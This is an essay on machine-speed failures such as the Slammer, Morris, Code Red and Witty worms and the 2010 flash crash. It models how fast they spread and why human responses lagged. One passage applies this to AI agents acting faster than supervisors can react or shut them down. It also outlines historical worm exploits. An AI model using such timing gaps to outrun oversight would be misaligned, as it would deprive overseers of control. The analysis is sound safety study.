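# Machine-speed failures in computer worms and algorithmic trading as precedents for AI

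## Two intervals that matter: before a failure and during it

On 25 January 2003 a computer worm called Slammer infected more than 90% of vulnerable computers within ten minutes, according to *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* by Moore, Paxson and colleagues. It carried no destructive instructions, but its traffic overloaded networks and database servers, airlines cancelled flights and cash machines failed. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by more than 5% within minutes and then recovered most of the loss, according to *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) by the CFTC and SEC, which regulate US futures and securities markets. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) put the temporary loss in market value at about $1 trillion.

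Both were machine-speed failures, meaning failures of automated systems that do most of their damage before a person can understand them and act. Such failures need not be instant. Ten minutes is enough for one alert engineer to look at a screen, but it is very little time for the staff of thousands of unconnected organisations to work out that something is wrong, especially when the trouble starts at about half past midnight in New York on a Saturday, as it did with Slammer.

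How much people can do about a machine-speed failure depends on two intervals. The warning lead is the time from the first usable sign of danger to the start of the failure. The reaction window is the time from the start of the failure until most of its damage is done. The two can differ greatly in length in the same event.

### Six months and ten minutes

A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer without human help. It gets into a computer through a flaw in software already running there. Slammer used a common kind of flaw, called a buffer overflow, in Microsoft's database software, SQL Server. In a buffer overflow, a program accepts more data than it has set aside memory for, and the excess spills into neighbouring memory. A sender who shapes the data carefully can make the computer run instructions of the sender's choosing. A vulnerable host is a computer on the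 network that has the flaw a given worm exploits. A computer without SQL Server or its smaller desktop edition was therefore not vulnerable to Slammer, even if it was badly maintained. A patch is a software update that removes a known flaw, so installing it takes the computer out of the vulnerable population.

Researchers discovered the SQL Server flaw in July 2002, and Microsoft released a patch before the flaw became public. Slammer appeared about six months later, and defenders then had about ten minutes to react. The warning period was at least 25,000 times as long as the reaction window.

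A warning is "usable" under this definition if it gives owners something to do, as the patch did. From July on, owners could learn which software had the flaw and what to install, but not whether or when anyone would write a worm for it. Some of the same researchers had argued in 2002, on theoretical grounds, that very fast worms were possible. That was a good prediction, but it identified no particular flaw, so the owner of a database server could not act on it. Even with the patch available, Moore and colleagues counted about 75,000 infected addresses, which they treat as a lower bound. Every one of those machines had gone without the patch through the whole warning lead.

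The two intervals also allow different kinds of action. During the warning lead, an owner could prevent infection. Once the worm was loose, operators could block its traffic at the network's edge, and within an hour many sites were doing so. This relieved the congestion, but the earliest filters went up long after the worm had infected almost all the susceptible machines. Moore and colleagues concluded that defences against worms this fast have to be automatic.

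### How an electronic market matches orders

As recently as the 1990s, most trades went through people on trading floors and at desks. Today an exchange runs a computer called the matching engine, which keeps the order book, a list of every unmatched offer to buy or sell, with its price and quantity.

The contract at the centre of the flash crash was the E-mini, an electronically traded futures contract on the S&P 500 share index. It pays out according to where the index stands on a set date, so traders use it to bet on the whole US stock market or to insure against a fall. According to *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, orders with better prices trade first, and orders at the same price trade in the order they arrive. Prices move in steps, or ticks, of a quarter of an index point, worth $12.50 per contract.

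Suppose buyers are waiting to buy 60 contracts at 1,100.00 and another 200 one tick lower, at 1,099.75. A seller in a hurry sends an order to sell 100 contracts at whatever price is available. The matching engine pairs the first 60 with the buyers at 1,100.00 and the other 40 with buyers at 1,099.75, so the market price drops by a tick even if nobody has decided that the shares are worth less. An order to sell 1,000 contracts would have pushed the price down much further.

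Liquidity, the buying and selling interest available near the current price, protects that price. Gensler (2010), then chairman of the CFTC, explained it in *Testimony of Chairman Gary Gensler Before the Senate Committee on Banking* as the ease with which people can trade given amounts without much effect on the price. He added that nobody can observe liquidity directly. Regulators infer it from the volume of trading, the gap between the best buying and selling prices, and the quantity of orders waiting in the order book. These indicators can conflict, as they did on 6 May 2010, when volume was very high while the waiting orders were disappearing.

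Intermediaries supply much of the waiting interest. A traditional market maker offers to buy slightly below the current price and sell slightly above it, earning the difference on many trades. This lets a seller trade at once even if the eventual buyer arrives a minute later. High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and hold little stock for long, now do much of this work, though not in quite the same way. In the days before the crash, when the E-mini accounts that Kirilenko and colleagues classed as high-frequency traders were net buyers in a given second, the price tended to rise in the next second and stay higher for some 20 seconds. In a summary for the LSE's business blog, the same researchers describe this as market timing, with the firms buying before prices rise and selling before they fall.

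Neither kind of intermediary wants to hold a large position. Over the four days that Kirilenko and colleagues studied, including the day of the crash, the combined net holdings of all these accounts never exceeded 6,000 E-mini contracts. On the afternoon of the crash, one investor's program was set to sell 75,000. The E-mini also had no designated market makers, so no firm had a duty to keep buying.

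These firms compete on speed because an exchange handles orders one at a time. When a price changes in one place and an outdated offer remains in another, the first program to reach that offer takes the whole profit. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, obtained the London Stock Exchange's complete message records for nine weeks of 2015, including the failed attempts that ordinary market data leave out. They found about one such race per minute in each large share. In the typical race, the winner beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second.

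Both intervals can be roughly estimated for the flash crash too. Gensler listed several signs of trouble between 2:00 and 2:30 p.m., including a jump in the number of New York shares that had tripped the exchange's automatic speed bumps, and at least eight investment funds whose prices had fallen by half or more. The large selling program started at about 2:32, and the E-mini reached its low at 2:45:28. Counted generously, the warning lead was about half an hour and the reaction window for the futures contract itself was about thirteen minutes. But it is doubtful that anyone could have used the signs at the time. Worrying news about European government debt had been pushing the market down all day, and Gensler's list dates from two weeks later, when people knew what to look for.

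### Human time and machine time

A person's minimum reaction time is somewhere under a second. *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (Johnson, Zhao and colleagues, 2012) cites a figure of about 650 milliseconds for a chess grandmaster to realise that the king is in checkmate. It also gives about one second as the least time anyone needs, in many activities, to notice such a cue and physically respond.

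Trading hardware was already much faster than that when they wrote. They mention a chip that prepared trades in 740 nanoseconds, or billionths of a second. The fastest published figure in Borrill's *Engineered Simultaneity* (2026) is 13.9 nanoseconds from the arrival of market data to the departure of an order. According to Deutsche Börse's *Insights into Trading System Dynamics* (2025), the equipment at its derivatives exchange allows reactions no faster than 2,787 nanoseconds. Around ten firms have total reaction times under 2,830 nanoseconds, which leaves at most 43 nanoseconds for their own part of the reaction.

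At these speeds, even the data an exchange publishes lags behind its transactions. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (Maciejewski, 2026) examined more than a year of data on one Chicago futures contract. The matching engine often processed consecutive transactions within a fraction of a microsecond (a millionth of a second) of each other, while the system that publishes them could send only one packet about every 7.5 microseconds. During bursts a queue formed and the publishing delay grew about tenfold, though it was still too short for a trader at a screen to notice.

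Organisations are slower than their members, because someone has to notice a problem, diagnose it, find a person with the authority to act and persuade that person. Many sites took an hour to start filtering Slammer, which was a fast response to a worm with an unusually easy signature to block. Diagnosis can take longer when the instruments mislead. The sociologist Charles Perrow writes in the encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal* that operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 followed their training and made matters worse. About two hours into the accident, a new arrival saw what the others had missed, and by the end more than half of the core had melted.

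The nanosecond figures describe single steps, so they can't be compared directly with the length of a whole failure. Slammer and the flash crash each consisted of a very large number of fast steps and took around ten minutes, hundreds of times longer than a human reflex. A person had time to press a button during either one, but people did not have time to understand the event and agree on which button to press.

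Computer worms and algorithmic trading failures interest people who ask whether an AI catastrophe would come with usable warnings. Like worms and trading algorithms, an AI agent, which is an AI system that takes actions through software tools as well as producing text, can take many steps while a supervisor reads one message. Someone who expects to notice a dangerous trend in time is relying on the warning lead before a failure, and someone who expects to shut a system down once it misbehaves is relying on the reaction window during it. Evidence about one interval only weakly supports conclusions about the other. Researchers can estimate both from the records of past worms and market crashes. Johnson and colleagues suggest that what they found in markets could arise in other systems that run near the limits of human response times, though their data come only from share prices.

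### Perrow on tight coupling

The idea that some systems leave no time to intervene arose from Three Mile Island and predates the other events here. Perrow set it out in *Normal Accidents* (1984; second edition 1999). Perrow calls a system tightly coupled if its processes run very fast and nobody can turn them off, if operators cannot isolate the failed parts from the rest, or if there is no other way to keep production going safely. A disturbance in such a system spreads, and for a time operators cannot recover from it. They may add to the damage, since at first they do not know what the problem is.

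Perrow's example of a loosely coupled system is a university. If a dean leaves, another can step in, courses can run in a different order, and the institution can reverse a bad decision next term. In a chemical plant, the reaction cannot be delayed, the steps have a fixed order, and there is little slack in materials or staff. People in a loosely coupled system can often improvise a remedy, but in a tightly coupled one the buffers and substitutes "must be thought of in advance". Perrow allows for exceptions such as Three Mile Island, where the staff used two pumps that were not designed to cool the core. One failed quickly, but the other ran for days.

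In Perrow's theory, a "normal accident" requires both tight coupling and interactive complexity, the tendency of small failures to combine in ways that neither designers nor operators foresaw. A dam is tightly coupled but simple. When it gives way, everyone understands what is happening but no one can stop it, so survival depends heavily on warning. Perrow reports that 3,000 people died at the Vaiont dam in Italy, where there was no warning, and only a few at the Teton dam in the United States, where there were a few hours of warning.

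Slammer looks more like a dam failure than like Three Mile Island. It exploited one known flaw by a simple mechanism, and it was hard to stop almost entirely because there was so little time to respond. The flash crash is closer to a normal accident in the full sense, because programs each doing roughly what their owners intended combined to produce a collapse that none of those owners had planned. *Accidents, Normal* names global financial markets as a possible recent addition to the list of risky systems.

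The combination creates a problem of authority. Fast processes call for an immediate response from the centre, while unexpected interactions call for judgement by the people closest to them, and Perrow saw no clear way to have both without massive and inefficient redesign. *Beyond Normal Accidents*, a critique from the field of systems safety, calls the theory "unnecessarily pessimistic" about dealing with such difficulties. Some of Perrow's own evidence supports the critics. Better organisation and equipment made air traffic control less tightly coupled than it once was. The Chicago exchange had likewise built some slack into the E-mini market before 2010, with a rule that paused trading for five seconds when a cascade of automatic sales threatened. The pause took effect on 6 May without anyone having to diagnose the crash first.

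## The Morris worm of 1988

Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell University, released his worm on the internet on the evening of Wednesday 2 November 1988, fourteen years before Slammer. It spread much more slowly than Slammer, but the people who ran the network still could not stop it in time. Spafford's *A Failure to Learn from the Past* calls it the first major network-wide attack on computer systems. A later AI worm, Morris II, is named after it.

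In 1988 the internet connected about 60,000 computers and served mainly researchers. It consisted of more than 500 networks, and no agency managed the whole, according to *Computer Security* (1989), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. Each site handled its own security. Morris wanted to show how weak that security was, according to *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit's ruling on his appeal. He designed the worm to spread widely, use little computing time and go unnoticed. It contained no instructions to destroy anything.

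### How the worm got in

The worm ran only on VAX and Sun-3 computers using versions of the Unix operating system derived from Berkeley's. *The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991) describes how it spread. One route was through sendmail, the program that handled email. Sendmail had a debugging option that let a sender put commands in place of the recipient's address, and many vendors and administrators left it switched on. Another route was through finger, a service that gives out details such as a user's full name and telephone number. The worm sent the finger server 536 bytes when the program had room for only 512, causing the same kind of overflow that Slammer later used.

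The worm also guessed passwords. Unix kept them in encrypted form in a file that any program could read, so the worm could encrypt its guesses and compare the results without making a failed login. It tried the account name, the user's own names, a built-in list of 432 words and finally the machine's spelling dictionary. Some sites reported that this quickly broke more than half of their passwords. A guessed password often opened the same person's accounts on other machines. Many machines also kept lists of trusted computers whose users could log in without a password, and the worm used those lists.

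Some people had noticed these weaknesses beforehand. *With Microscope and Tweezers* (Eichin and Rochlis, 1989) reports that several people had told Berkeley the debugging option was on by default, but the next release still had it on. MIT's Project Athena, which ran much of the campus computing, had switched it off. *A Tour of the Worm* (Seeley, 1989) adds that students at Santa Cruz broke in through a similar overflow in finger in May 1988. An administrator there saw that the finger server had the same flaw, but apparently nobody logged a report with Berkeley. There was therefore at least five months' warning of the finger flaw and longer for the debugging option, though computer owners had no patch for finger to install.

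### From Wednesday evening to the following Tuesday

Cornell's mail logs show that the worm was tested or launched at 5:02 p.m. Eastern time and infected a second Cornell machine two minutes later. The appeal court found that Morris released the worm from a computer at MIT to hide where it came from. Spafford puts the infection of a public machine at MIT at about 6 p.m., while Seeley, who gives Pacific times, puts it at the equivalent of 9 p.m. Eastern. A missed time-zone conversion may explain the gap, because their times for a later patch also differ by three hours.

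The worm had reached Stanford by 9 p.m. At 10:04 it reached a gateway machine at Berkeley, where two programmers soon noticed an unusual load. Staff at MIT's Media Lab saw strange processes some time after 10 and took them for a runaway local program. They killed the processes and went out for dinner, and only afterwards worked out that something was arriving by mail. The lab's link to the campus network first went down at 11:40, about when the Berkeley group identified the mail route and began shutting services off.

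Seeley followed one machine at the University of Utah. Its load average, the number of jobs waiting to run, was normally between 0.5 and 2 at that time of the evening. The worm infected the machine at 11:49 p.m. Eastern time. The load reached 5 at 12:21 and 16 at 1:01. At 1:06, 77 minutes after infection, the machine hit its limit of 100 running processes and became unusable. An administrator killed all the copies at 1:20, but 21 minutes later reinfection had pushed the load to 27.

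A programmer working with the Berkeley group posted the first public warning at about 2:30 on Thursday morning. The astronomer Clifford Stoll estimated in the National Computer Security Center's *Proceedings of the Virus Post-Mortem Meeting* (1988) that by about 4 a.m. the worm had infected roughly 1,000 machines and the overloaded network was slowing its spread. Just before 6 a.m. Keith Bostic of Berkeley sent out a fix for sendmail. He also advised sites to rename their compiler, the program that turns source code into something a machine can run. The advice was sound because the worm had to compile part of itself on every new machine, however it got in.

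Many sites disconnected from the network on Thursday. The Defense Communications Agency closed the mail links between the military network and the research network at 11:30 a.m., and the research institute SRI shut down more than 120 machines at noon. The worm's route through the finger service remained unclear until the evening. At about 6 p.m. an MIT network engineer saw an attack coming from a machine that everyone thought was safe because its debugging option was off. The worm was running there under a user name that only the finger service used. A colleague guessed how the overflow worked and proved it with a harmless test program. Bostic posted a repair for finger at 10:18 p.m.

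Nobody yet knew whether the worm had altered files or left something behind that would do damage later. To find out, groups at MIT and Berkeley had to decompile it (work back from the machine instructions to readable source code), mostly by hand. The Berkeley group was lucky that about 40 leading Unix programmers and administrators were in town for an annual workshop. MIT finished at about 5 a.m. on Friday and Berkeley at about 9. They found no destructive code. By Friday evening most sites were clear, and by Tuesday 8 November traffic was close to normal. Some sites were still off the network three weeks later because they doubted its security.

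### One copy in seven

Morris had tried to prevent the pile-up that stalled the Utah machine. Each new copy of the worm checked for a copy already running on the same computer. If it found one, the two exchanged random numbers and the loser set a flag to quit. But an administrator could have defeated this with a decoy, a small program that answered like a worm and made every real copy quit. Morris therefore made about one copy in seven keep running regardless. Spafford calls these copies "immortal" because they never took part in the check again.

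The losing copies did not quit immediately either. The program acted on the flag only after trying more than ten words from its list as passwords, which Seeley estimated took at least 15 minutes.

A machine in the physics department at the University of Chicago logged more than 225 attempts through finger between midnight and 7:30 a.m., all from Cornell, or about 30 an hour. Suppose that every attempt had succeeded and that losers left after exactly 15 minutes. Without the one-in-seven rule, the machine would have held a steady eight or nine copies: one survivor, and seven or eight that had lost and not yet quit. With the rule, about four of each hour's 30 arrivals never leave. For r arrivals an hour, the number of copies after t hours is roughly

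1 + (6/7)(r/4) + (r/7)t

where the middle term counts the losers still running and the last term the immortals. At 30 arrivals an hour this gives about 12 copies after one hour, 20 after three and 40 after seven and a half. Only the last term grows, and it grows until someone restarts the machine.

Morris relied on restarts to clear accumulated copies of the worm. According to the Second Circuit, he assumed that a typical computer would be shut down every week or two. If a machine restarts every ten days and can tolerate five leftover copies, the one-in-seven rule is harmless at up to 35 reinfections per restart cycle, or three to four a day. The Chicago machine was receiving about 720 infection attempts a day. With a ratio of one in 70, the same number of copies would have taken ten times as long to accumulate, but any ratio above zero would still have allowed the number to grow.

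Real machines could fill faster than the formula suggests, because the check failed under load. Eichin and Rochlis found that when several copies arrived within the same few seconds, or when a busy machine answered too slowly, the check failed and the new copy kept running. The check removed copies less often as more of them accumulated on a machine. New copies also started with no record of where earlier copies had been, so they attacked the machines they had just come from.

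Even a losing copy did a good deal of work before it quit, and Seeley thought the weak control might be a deliberate compromise between spreading fast and staying hidden rather than an accident. The court took the simpler view that Morris had underestimated the rate of reinfection. Either way, the overload did most of the harm and exposed the worm. A version with working controls might have gone unnoticed for much longer. Experts told GAO that a slightly improved program could have stayed hidden for weeks while it changed files.

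### Why the response took a day

The first partial repair came about nine hours after the first sightings, and the repair for finger came about 25 hours after them. By then the worm had long since reached most of the places it would reach. Skilled people had hours to react and were awake for much of that time, but they were still too late.

Misdiagnosis caused part of the delay. At 7:30 on Thursday morning, the machines at Purdue University were too overloaded to display mail, including Bostic's warning about the worm. Spafford, who worked there, blamed a recurring hardware fault and asked for a restart. The military network's monitoring centre noticed nothing unusual because the worm's traffic looked like routine activity.

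Partial knowledge also delayed the response. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory repaired sendmail on one machine, reconnected it as a test and saw it reinfected. At 2:50 p.m., Spafford publicly warned that the sendmail repair was not enough by itself. People at Berkeley and MIT had known this for more than 12 hours, but nobody had published it. Edward Wang at Berkeley had worked out the finger attack by about 8 a.m. and emailed a colleague, who did not read the message for more than 12 hours.

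Sites caused the most damaging delay themselves. Once administrators knew that the worm came by mail, many switched off their mail service. Eichin and Rochlis call this a serious mistake. The worm had other routes and kept spreading inside these sites, while the repairs, which were sent mostly by mail, could not get in. Machines that relayed mail for others also went down, which delayed some critical messages by as much as 20 hours. At 3:10 a.m., the Media Lab posted a notice telling its users that mail would stay off until somebody had both a cure and a way to spread the news without email.

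Complete disconnection worked well for the site that did it. Livermore cut its links early and kept in touch with Berkeley by telephone. But other sites lost a relay and whatever the disconnected site had learned. Berkeley and MIT never left the network, which is a large part of why they could work together. At the other extreme, Los Alamos National Laboratory had no Unix expert on site, received conflicting advice, and did not get a copy of the first patch until Thursday evening.

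Morris's own attempt to help was held up in the same way. When he saw how fast the worm was multiplying, he phoned Andy Sudduth, a friend at Harvard. At 3:34 a.m. on Thursday, Sudduth posted an anonymous message to a widely read mailing list with three steps that would stop the worm, including a repair for finger. Nobody else published the finger attack for about another 16 hours. But the message went through a relay that was down for most of the crisis. Eichin and Rochlis write that it was delayed there for 20 hours and took another six to reach MIT, but the time stamps they reproduce show it arriving at 5:59 a.m. on Saturday, about 50 hours after Sudduth sent it.

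Prompt delivery might not have changed much. The message had a made-up address and ended with the sender hoping the whole thing was a hoax, and administrators that night had no good way to tell a real repair from a malicious one. Those who met at the National Computer Security Center on 8 November proposed a bank of telephone lines playing recorded instructions, so that administrators could get help without relying on the network. They also asked for a permanent coordination centre, and the Pentagon's research agency set up an emergency response team, CERT, soon afterwards.

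### Where the figure of 6,000 came from

Most accounts say that the worm infected 6,000 machines, a tenth of the internet. Eichin and Rochlis, who were there when the figure originated, trace it to a television interview. On Thursday night, two MIT officials told a Boston television crew that the internet had 60,000 computers and that the worm had infected perhaps 10% of the 2,000 at MIT. Reporters applied the 10%, which was "a pure guess", to the whole internet, and some reported the result as "at least 6,000".

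The extrapolation would be weak even if the guess about MIT was right, because the share of vulnerable hosts varied widely between sites. SRI found that between a third and a half of the machines it had shut down were infected. The University of Pennsylvania logged 210 infection attempts in 12 hours but had no susceptible machines. GAO found that nobody had made an official count, partly because no organization was responsible for making one. Its report cites a Harvard researcher who questioned users over the internet and estimated that 1,000 to 3,000 machines were infected. Spafford put the share at under 5%, or fewer than 3,000 machines. These estimates are also rough, but they rest on more than one campus, so 1,000 to 3,000 is the safer figure. GAO's own summary still says the worm "reportedly" infected up to 6,000 machines.

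Estimates of the cost are even rougher. The Harvard researcher put it between $100,000 and $10 million for the whole incident. Livermore alone reported losing $100,000, mostly in staff time, so the bottom of that range is certainly too low.

### The conviction

A jury convicted Morris under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which GAO had described as untried against programs of this kind. In May 1990 the court sentenced him to three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. On appeal, Morris argued that the government had to prove he intended to cause the loss as well as to get into the computers. The Second Circuit upheld the conviction in 1991. It held that the law required intent only for the unauthorised access, so it did not matter that the overload came from a miscalculation.

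## How Code Red and Slammer spread

The Morris worm found new targets in lists stored on the machines it had already infected. Random guessing would rarely have found a target in 1988, because so few internet addresses were in use. By 2001, enough addresses were in use for guessing to work. Code Red and Slammer both tried one random address after another, so a few numbers are enough to estimate how fast each should have spread.

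### Code Red and the growth equation

Code Red exploited a flaw in Microsoft's web server software. Microsoft released a patch on 26 June 2001, and the first version of the worm appeared about two weeks later. *Code-Red*, by Moore, Shannon and Brown, explains that this version did little harm because every copy started its random number generator from the same value, and so tried the same addresses in the same order. On 19 July a version without this error began to spread. It infected more than 359,000 machines in under 14 hours, peaking at 2,000 a minute. It stopped spreading at midnight UTC, as its author had programmed it to.

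Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, fitted this outbreak with the logistic equation, which also describes epidemics in a limited population. Let N be the number of vulnerable hosts and a the share of them that the worm has infected. Let K be the number of vulnerable hosts that one infected machine finds and infects per unit of time at the very start, when nearly everything it finds is new. Later on, a share a of its finds already have the worm, so it makes only K(1 − a) new infections per unit of time. With Na infected machines all doing this, the number of new infections in a short time dt is Na × K(1 − a) × dt. Dividing by N and by dt gives

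da/dt = K·a(1 − a)

K depends on how fast a machine scans, meaning how many addresses it tries per second. Internet addresses were 32-bit numbers, so there were 2^32 of them, or about 4.3 billion. If a machine tries s random addresses a second, each try has a chance of N/2^32 of reaching a vulnerable host, and so

K = s × N / 2^32

Staniford and colleagues simulated a worm that tried 10 addresses a second in a population of 300,000 vulnerable hosts. Its growth matched a K of 2.6 per hour, close to the 2.5 the formula gives.

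While a is small, the factor (1 − a) is close to 1 and the growth is exponential. The doubling time, in which the number of infected computers doubles during early growth, is then ln 2/K, or about 0.69/K. As a approaches 1, most scans that reach a vulnerable host find the worm already there, and growth dies away. The solution is an S-shaped curve,

a = 1 / (1 + e^(−K(t − T)))

where T is the moment at which the worm has half of the vulnerable hosts.

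Because K contains N, a worm spreads faster in a large vulnerable population than in a small one, and each patched machine slows its spread to all the others. Code Red roughly demonstrated this when it started spreading again on 1 August. The code was the same, but K had dropped from 1.8 to about 0.7 per hour. Staniford and colleagues inferred that owners had fixed more than half of the vulnerable systems in the 11 days between the two outbreaks. That estimate is probably too high, because Moore and colleagues probed a random sample of the machines infected in July and found that only about 32% had the patch before the worm returned.

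The equation assumes that every infected machine scans at the same speed, that nobody patches or switches off a machine during the outbreak, and that the network can carry all the traffic. None of these assumptions is quite true. Each machine infected with Code Red made about 11 attempts a second, and with 359,000 hosts the formula gives a K of 3.3 per hour. The two teams' fits to the July data gave 1.6 and 1.8. An error of a factor of two is large, but the formula can still distinguish a worm that takes most of a day to spread from one that takes a few minutes.

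### Why Slammer was so much faster

Each machine infected with Code Red ran about 100 connection attempts in parallel. Each attempt waited for an answer or gave up, and most random addresses never answer. The machine made 11 attempts a second in total, so a single attempt took about nine seconds, nearly all of it spent waiting.

Slammer could infect a machine without needing a reply from it. The whole worm fitted into one 404-byte packet, and an infected machine sent out copies as fast as its internet link allowed. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports an average of about 4,000 scans a second per infected machine during early growth, and 26,000 a second from the fastest machine observed.

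With 4,000 scans a second and 75,000 vulnerable hosts, K is about 0.07 per second, which gives a doubling time of about 10 seconds. Starting from one infected machine, the equation gives 66 after one minute and about 4,100 after two, or 5.5% of the total. The worm reaches 90% of the machines 72 seconds later. Someone who noticed it at the two-minute mark would have had little more than a minute to respond, even though 94% of the vulnerable machines were still clean.

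Most accounts give Slammer's measured doubling time as 8.5 seconds, but that is probably the time in which the number of infected machines grew by a factor of e, or about 2.7. In their first analysis, Moore and colleagues estimated the growth rate K at 7 per minute and called this equivalent to doubling every 8.5 seconds. But 60 seconds divided by 7 is 1/K, the time for growth by a factor of e. The doubling time for that K is about 6 seconds. *The Top Speed of Flash Worms* (Staniford, Moore and colleagues, 2004), a later paper by several of the same researchers, correctly calls the 8.5 seconds a "time constant".

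Code Red's published doubling time of 37 minutes seems to have the same error, since 37 minutes is 1/K for a K of 1.6 per hour. Its real doubling time was about 26 minutes. Both worms' figures are off by the same factor, so Slammer still spread about 260 times as fast. But the error does change the estimate for Slammer's first minute. Doubling every 8.5 seconds would turn one infected machine into about 130, while a K of 7 per minute gives about 1,100.

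| | Code Red, July 2001 | Slammer, January 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Scans per second per machine | about 11 | about 4,000 |
| Infected addresses counted | 359,000 | 75,000 |
| K from the formula | 3.3 per hour | 4.2 per minute |
| K fitted to the data | 1.6 to 1.8 per hour | about 7 per minute |
| Doubling time from the fitted K | 23 to 26 minutes | about 6 seconds |

For Slammer, by contrast, the formula's result is too low. The gap would close if there had been 125,000 vulnerable hosts instead of 75,000, or if infected machines had averaged about 6,700 scans a second each. Since 75,000 is a lower bound, uncounted hosts probably explain some of the gap.

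Slammer followed the S-curve only at first. After about three minutes its total scanning rate peaked at more than 55 million scans a second and levelled off, because large parts of the network had no capacity left. If 75,000 machines had all kept up 4,000 scans a second, the total would have been 300 million. The copies were competing for bandwidth, so each new infection added fewer scans than the one before. The S-curve equation, which ignores bandwidth limits, predicts that the worm would have infected 90% of vulnerable hosts in a little over three minutes. The published estimate of more than 90% within ten minutes is consistent with a slower finish, though the few extra minutes did not help defenders.

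### Damage from a worm that only copied itself

A single server infected with Slammer could fill its site's link to the internet and cut off every other computer there. Routers and switches crashed because they had to handle too many packets and too many new destinations.

Bank of America said that most of its 13,000 cash machines could not process transactions for part of Saturday, according to a news report archived by the Information Security News mailing list. Continental Airlines delayed and cancelled flights after Slammer overwhelmed its online ticketing systems and airport kiosks. CBS News' *Internet Worm Keeps Striking* reported that an emergency call centre outside Seattle, serving two police departments and at least 14 fire departments, switched to pencil and paper for hours. Howard Schmidt, a White House adviser on computer security, admitted that the effect on cash machines had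 surprised even experts. Early reports suggested that the banks' private networks shared some lines with the public internet.

Slammer entered the Davis-Besse nuclear plant through a consultant's line that bypassed the company's firewall, which would have blocked it. According to the US nuclear regulator (NRC, 2003), the plant's computers began to slow down in the morning. By 4:50 p.m. the display that shows operators the plant's main safety readings had failed, and it stayed down for 4 hours and 50 minutes. The plant's process computer failed soon afterwards and stayed down for more than six hours. The worm did not affect the control and protection systems, so the NRC did not consider the event significant.

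The safety display went down about 16 hours after the outbreak began. The internet as a whole had only minutes to react, but this organisation had most of a working day while its own network visibly got worse. Its computer engineers had not heard of the patch Microsoft had released six months earlier.

### What the monitors could not see

Most of the evidence on Slammer's spread comes from monitors that recorded traffic to scattered blocks of addresses, many of them unused. The monitors used by Moore and colleagues effectively covered about one address in 16,000. A monitor could detect an infected machine only once that machine happened to scan it, so nobody knows when any particular machine was infected, and the researchers never found the first machine infected.

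Moore and colleagues inferred the ten-minute figure from Slammer's total scanning rate. They calculated that at its peak rate the worm would cover more than 90% of the internet in a little over ten minutes. Evenly random scans at that rate would need only about three minutes, so the true reaction window may have been shorter. Johannes Ullrich, who ran the D-Shield monitoring network and watched the worm spread, told CBS News that "basically within one minute, the game was over". The most accurate record, from the University of Wisconsin, has a gap starting at 2 minutes and 40 seconds, just before the peak.

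The number of infected machines is also uncertain. Slammer's author made mistakes in the random number generator, so each copy cycled through a limited set of addresses, and many copies never reached a network monitor. Two days after the outbreak, *Internet Recovering From Slammer Attack* (Gaudin, 2003) reported an estimate by the antivirus company F-Secure of up to 200,000 infected computers. *The Spread of the Witty Worm* (Shannon and Moore, 2004) later gave a range of 75,000 to 100,000.

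Counting addresses can overstate the number of infected machines. In their study of Code Red, Moore and colleagues recorded about two million infected addresses over two weeks in August 2001, but no more than 143,000 were active in any ten-minute period. Many of the machines belonged to home users and small businesses, whose internet providers gave them a new address every time they connected.

### The prediction

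The idea of a worm this fast was public within a month of Code Red. In August 2001 Nicholas Weaver described a worm that could infect every vulnerable server on the internet in under 15 minutes. Staniford (2001) replied in *Flash Worms* with a variant that would take less than 30 seconds. *Flash Worms and congestion* (Staniford, 2001) quotes Jose Nazario's complaint that both ideas were gaining "blind acceptance" from people who did not understand the dynamics.

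In a 2002 paper, Staniford and colleagues simulated worms in a population of 300,000 vulnerable hosts. Raising the scan rate from 10 to 100 a second cut the infection time to under an hour. Adding a list of 10,000 targets, prepared in advance, and a way for the worm's copies to avoid duplicating each other's scans cut it to about 15 minutes. The list helped so much because a worm that starts from one machine spends most of its time on the flat early part of the S-curve.

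Scott Bradner, a columnist for *Network World*, wrote after Slammer that the paper had met some scepticism and that its authors were now "more than vindicated" (Bradner (2003), in *Doing better than Andy*). They were right about the timescale and, if anything, too cautious. Slammer spread that fast by a cruder method than the one they had studied most closely. It had no target list and its copies did not coordinate, but it scanned at 40 times the highest rate in their simulations.

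### Witty, a worm that destroyed its hosts

The Witty worm, released on 19 March 2004, destroyed the machines it infected, but gradually enough that most of them passed it on first. After every 20,000 copies it sent out, it overwrote a small, randomly chosen piece of the hard disk. At the average speed that Shannon and Moore measured, this happened about once a minute. The outbreak peaked after about 45 minutes. Twelve hours after the start, half of the infected machines were inactive, which the researchers thought was mainly because the worm had crashed them.

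Witty attacked firewalls and other security software from Internet Security Systems, so its victims were people who had tried to protect themselves. The flaw became public on 18 March, along with corrected versions of the software, and the worm started the following evening. Users had about a day to update, compared with six months for Slammer.

Shannon and Moore estimated that Witty infected at most 12,000 computers. People who ran less common software had thought they were fairly safe from worms, because a random scan would rarely find them. A high scan rate removes that protection. At the peak of the spread, Witty's hosts each sent an average of 970 packets a second. At that rate, starting from the 160 infected machines that the monitors saw after 30 seconds, the growth equation predicts that the worm would reach 90% of 12,000 hosts about 40 minutes later, which is close to what happened.

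The first seconds do not fit the equation, and researchers disagree about why. The monitors recorded 110 infected machines within ten seconds. Shannon and Moore calculated that a single copy had practically no chance of spreading that quickly, and concluded that the attacker had started from a prepared list or from machines they already controlled. In *Exploiting Underlying Structure for Detailed Reconstruction of an Internet-scale Event*, Kumar, Paxson and Weaver (2005) worked out the worm's random numbers from the recorded packets, identified the machine that launched it and concluded that the attack had deliberately targeted a US military base.

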